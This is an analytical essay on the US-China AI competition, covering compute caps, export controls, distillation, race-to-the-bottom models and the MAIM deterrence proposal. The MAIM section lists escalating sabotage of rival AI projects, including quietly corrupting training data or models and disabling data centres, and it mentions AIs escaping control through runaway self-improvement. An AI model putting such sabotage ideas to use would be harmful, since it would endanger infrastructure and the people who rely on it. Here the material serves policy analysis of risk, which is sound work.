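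The gap looks smaller in percentage terms. Caixin Global (2026) reported the Stanford AI Index's figure of 2.7%, while ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index.

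| Measure | Date | How far China's best models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | 2026 edition | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | January 2026 | 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis | 8 December 2026 | 18 points |

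These measures are hard to compare, and even on a single index, a gap in points does not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by 8 points and four months in 2026. But at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year since late 2024, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The evidence on dangerous abilities is even more limited. CAISI estimated the cyber capability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

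The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index widened partly because the test changed. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for agents, where Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

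In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) links China's AI difficulties to export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The remote-access rule is too recent to explain much of December's result, since existing data centres have until February to get a licence.

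### Scarcity, efficiency and copying

A rough calculation shows how large a gap scarce compute could cause by itself:

months behind = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Parrack's compute ratios are about 3.5 to 1 between leading American and Chinese laboratories and 9 to 1 between the two countries. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, these ratios correspond to delays of about 5½ and 10 months. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months falls between them. Scarce compute could therefore explain the whole gap if Chinese methods are about as good as American ones.

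Individual companies may do better than that. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has at least 36 times DeepSeek's compute, which would imply a 16-month delay. DeepSeek was only about eight months behind in CAISI's tests, so it would have to get about six times as much out of each chip, through better methods, tighter focus or copying.

Chinese developers have reasons to use computing power sparingly. Bloomberg Intelligence describes their approach as leaner than the American one, perhaps with some loss of performance. DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although that share may be inflated because developers tend to cite their own work. Scarcity does not seem to have given Chinese developers a lasting advantage in running costs, however. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 on Artificial Analysis's index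 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01. These prices are weak evidence about training efficiency.

The other explanation is copying through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the compute that the stronger model's developer used to work out how to produce such answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it.

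How much distillation has helped China narrow the AI gap with the US is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reject it as the only explanation. No public study estimates how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own research, so any percentage would be a guess.

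Chinese developers can copy American companies by distilling models trained with far more compute. If every country followed the same limit, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy. So if copying matters a lot, China's progress under chip restrictions understates how much a worldwide limit would slow AI development.

### What happens when the limit ends?

A limit on how developers use chips does not stop them from acquiring more, so when it ends they could move a much larger stock into research at once. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, total compute quadruples during a 12-month cap that limits research to 15% of compute. Returning to 50% when the cap ends would immediately make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The cap would therefore delay the transition by less than three months, from 18 months to just under 21. Progress that would have taken 10.4 months without a cap would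 take 8.6 months after it ended, leaving less time to respond to problems during the most dangerous stage.

The best remedy is to limit the stock of chips as well. If total compute also stayed constant for those 12 months and then resumed its normal growth, the delay would be about nine and a half months, provided manufacturers did not stockpile chips in the meantime. Regulators could also raise the permitted research share gradually. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but he sees more promise in adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle.

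China's stockpile is smaller. Under the model's square-root relationship, releasing the H200s held in Hong Kong would speed up Chinese research by only about 10%.

### Can developers move to uncapped uses?

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute to reason for longer or try a problem several times. A cap on training runs doesn't limit this. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that a gain equivalent to one point on Epoch AI's capability index takes about 16–35% more compute when the model is running. Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 14 points a year, so making up for a year without better models would take between 8 and 67 times as much compute per task. That is expensive for ordinary customers, but a government might pay for it in a few important cyber operations.

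Larsen and Dean's limit on AI research also counts internal reasoning that supports capabilities research, and customers' conversations that a company later uses for training. They list compute outside the company as a loophole, since a developer could have another firm run the forbidden work. Customers could also still use AI dangerously. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute serving customers more than doubles, which would let people run more copies of today's models, including for cyberattacks. The share for detecting misuse rises in about the same proportion, but this helps only if the detectors work.

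### Will dangerous models need less and less compute?

Better methods steadily weaken any fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
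| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

Regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and small clusters that inspectors could not find would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The decline may be slower for small-scale training, the kind that matters most for hidden projects. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 1.5-fold rate at that scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. A limit that covers research should also slow the discovery of methods that weaken it, though Barnett's results suggest that some useful methods would still appear under very strict caps. Barnett therefore recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions. These could address discoveries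 that need too little compute for a cap to prevent, but compliance would be harder to verify.

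## Do the limits make the competition itself more dangerous?

A limit that slows AI development can still make a catastrophe more likely if it leads one side to skimp on safety, hide its work or start a war. The American chip controls have probably pushed China to work harder to make its own chips, but there is little evidence so far that they have made AI developers in either country more reckless. Models of technology races have mixed results. A larger American lead would lower the risk if it put China too far behind to gamble, but could raise it if China stayed close and became more hostile.

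### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

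Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.6. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so its head start is worth 30% of the speed that a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could overtake it by going just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The leader is secure only once it has cut its own safety to 0.5. The second team would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, and it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 anyway if it lets the leader finish. In general,

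leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (at most 1)

and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that, or 50% in this example.

| Capability gap | Risk at enmity 0.3 | Risk at enmity 0.6 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Chip controls can change both the gap and the enmity. If they widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the risk would still be 50%. If enmity rose to 1, the risk would increase to 60% despite the wider gap.

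Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This suggests that openness alone may not calm a race, although inspectors who enforce a limit do more than reveal who is ahead.

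The result depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

Here *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and an 88% chance if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, a team gains little by cutting corners, so both sides are more careful, and the race is safer if they know each other's capabilities. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If governments come to believe that whoever achieves full recursive self-improvement first will win everything, they could take more risks as a result, even if they are wrong.

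Misjudging a rival can also make competition more dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built intercontinental missiles as fast as they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Washington could make a similar mistake about China's hidden chips, since estimates of how many China has smuggled in differ by more than a million.

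### When does a wider lead lower the risk?

A wider gap never raises the risk in the two-team example above. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait until they have learned to use a technology safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back from using unsafe technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on unsafe technology, and catching up lowers the shared risk.

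*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the side that is behind acts recklessly. Participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in an experiment are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the finding at least shows that the behaviour occurs in people as well as in mathematical models.

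China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Its best models are months behind America's, and its companies have invented methods that American laboratories use. A lag of several years might make China give up on matching the frontier, but four years of controls have not produced one. Controls that keep China seven or eight months behind and increase hostility could leave it in the most dangerous position in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model.

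A close race doesn't have to be reckless either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Both face a disaster if their technology gets too far ahead of safety research. They race when this danger is small, but if it is large enough, equally matched firms can pause together, provided their technology is not yet far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point they race, because they already face so much of the risk. On this account, two rivals should agree to slow down early, although that is when they are least likely to see the need.

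Rivals also have to be able to see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that want to stop if and only if their rivals do. When the firms cannot see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

### Four ways a limit could backfire

The side that loses access to chips may treat the loss as an attack and mobilise. The leader may hurry to use an advantage that will not last. Either side may move its work into secret or military programmes. Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories could also make a crisis there more dangerous. There is good evidence for the first effect but not much for the other three.

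In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. A clear case came in autumn 2025, when China tightened its rare-earth controls days after Washington widened the Entity List. China has also mobilised engineers to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which ASML has never been able to ship there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. The project is a fairly direct response to being denied such a machine, though it began before the 2022 controls.

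Making chips is different from racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear intent on such a race, and they warn the United States against provoking one. China's official defence budget also shows no sudden mobilisation. It grew by 7.2% in 2025, the same rate as in each of the two previous years, although it excludes much military research.

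American officials and companies talk about hurrying. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as people, and the Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic and other advocates of strict controls also see a limited window for using the American lead in compute. But they conclude that Washington should tighten the controls, and Anthropic wants to use part of the lead to proceed more cautiously. But it is hard to find a case where someone decided to speed up because of the controls and would not have done so because of ordinary competition.

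Whether the United States has a limited time to act on its lead in compute depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows. In Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, the lead shrinks by more than half between 2027 and 2030 if production grows strongly, which would give Washington a reason to act while it was furthest ahead. If production grows weakly, the lead widens and Washington loses nothing by waiting.

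Beijing could also come to believe it is running out of time. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is conjecture, and Xi's three meetings with Trump in 2026 do not fit it well.

No government has capped AI research yet, so nobody has had to hide research to evade a cap. The most worrying precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the government greatly expanded in secret after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. To keep the programme hidden from other countries, the government blamed contaminated meat, so the people living nearby did not learn what had made them ill.

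Military AI programmes are already growing, for reasons other than escaping limits. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and in mid-2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The administration's AI plan also called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If Congress capped civilian research but exempted defence, developers could continue their work in these military programmes. China has become more secretive too. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

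### Taiwan

Taiwan's disputed status was a possible cause of war long before AI chips mattered, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Chip controls add a separate problem, because the more completely they cut China off from TSMC, the less China would lose if a war stopped the company's factories. When Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, such a war would have hurt both China and the United States.

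If a blockade stopped TSMC, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips. Much of Huawei's far smaller output might continue, though Huawei would probably find it even harder to get foreign memory chips.

A blockade would still be a slow way to win an AI race. If the United States has seven times China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it has about 20 million. If China added a million a year for five years, it would still have fewer than 8 million. By then many of the American chips would be worn out or obsolete, so a long blockade could eventually reverse the lead. Beijing would have the most reason to act if an American breakthrough were only a year away, but a blockade would do little to stop it.

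China's conduct so far also suggests motives that predate the chip limits. It held large military exercises around Taiwan in April and December 2025, and presented both as warnings against Taiwanese independence. Because of chips, the United States would lose more in a war over Taiwan and China might lose less, but there is no public evidence that this has changed either government's plans.

### Does a lead make developers more careful?

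The best safety argument for controls is that a developer with no close rival has no reason to cut corners. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the gap between the two best teams, and today both are American and probably only months apart. Export controls can put China another year behind without easing the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that in this domestic race, three laboratories would get from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the share of compute that all three spent on research to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

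These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the laboratories' eagerness to win at the level that would make them race that fast. Gan's explanation of why they race is more useful. The contest for first place accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each laboratory ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

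A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In Gan's model, the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, does not slow the race at all. A lead over China would therefore make American AI safer mainly if a law also bound all the leading American developers. Without such a law, they would probably use the lead to compete with one another.

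Supporters of controls also expect scarcity to push the weaker side to negotiate. The NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, is an encouraging example. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb, but the existing nuclear powers were visibly far ahead, and members of the treaty got help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows how such a bargain can hold without outside enforcement. The leader keeps sharing other discoveries as long as the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

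The American controls create scarcity but involve no sharing. China has kept talking about AI as Washington tightened the controls, which is some evidence for the optimistic view, but China has not offered to limit its own compute. The 2025 trade deal over the Entity List and rare earths suggests that scarcity can bring both sides to talks, but the deal reduced controls on each side and set no limit on AI.

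### Threatening each other's data centres

Another proposal, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), accepts that the two countries will not trust each other and relies on threats of sabotage instead. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the others. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged before completion has less reason to begin.

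The attacks would become gradually more severe:

- Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the model, as the Stuxnet computer worm once damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
- If all this fails, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

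Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI developers are easy to spy on and large data centres are hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep data centres vulnerable and suggest an agreement not to fortify them, like the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only answers customers' questions. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could see the site from space and would have strong reason to attack it.

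In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, threats back up an existing deal, whereas in MAIM they come first and may lead to inspections later. Governments in Plan A deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of the deal, and public research lets each see what the others are doing. Gan's model offers some support for this openness. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

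### Would the threats work?

The first difficulty is knowing when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a strike, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM assumes. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that runaway self-improvement might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

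Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that there is a clear line, which is crossed when a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors without human help. They expect this process to take months or years. They also argue that a somewhat vague line can still deter, since nobody has shut down the American power grid even though Washington's response is uncertain. Their point about vagueness is fair, but automated research is hard to tell from ordinary use of AI, even for inspectors, so a government could easily attack too late or attack a data centre that wasn't doing such research.

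Escalation is the more frightening problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese cyberattack alone might risk nuclear war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, fear that a state with poor intelligence would strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. Their case for warnings and inspections is convincing, but their advice to build up the means of sabotage is less so, because a rival that found malicious code in its data centres could hardly tell whether it was meant for deterrence or for a first strike.

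Credibility depends on the kind of attack. A state gains by attacking if the chance that its rival would come to dominate it is higher than

(chance of war × harm of war) ÷ (chance the attack works × harm of domination)

Suppose a government thinks war would be twice as bad as domination. A covert cyberattack with a 1% chance of starting a war and a 50% chance of success is worthwhile if the chance of domination is above 4%. A missile strike with a 10% chance of starting a war and an 80% chance of success is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why covert sabotage is more plausible than an open attack. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over software that many officials still regard as science fiction, unless an intelligence explosion was visibly under way.

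Even a credible threat might not deter. Rehman and colleagues, and Abecassis separately, observe that a state which races and is sabotaged loses its AI project, and it loses the project too if it stops voluntarily. Take a project that costs 5, would be worth 100, and has a 90% chance of being sabotaged:

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

The attempt is still worth making, but if sabotage also brought sanctions that lowered the payoff by 10, the expected result would fall to −4. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that this spending would reveal its intentions. That makes MAIM more a way to gain time and information than a way to stop superintelligence. Plan A might do somewhat better, since a state that broke the deal could lose all its chips and the benefits of the deal.

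Protecting AI projects would create another danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became secure against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Yet American companies have good reasons to improve their security now, because weak security lets China steal models and shortens the lead that is supposed to allow time for caution. Since the same security would also make sabotage harder, Washington cannot easily prevent theft while leaving its laboratories vulnerable enough to keep the standoff stable.
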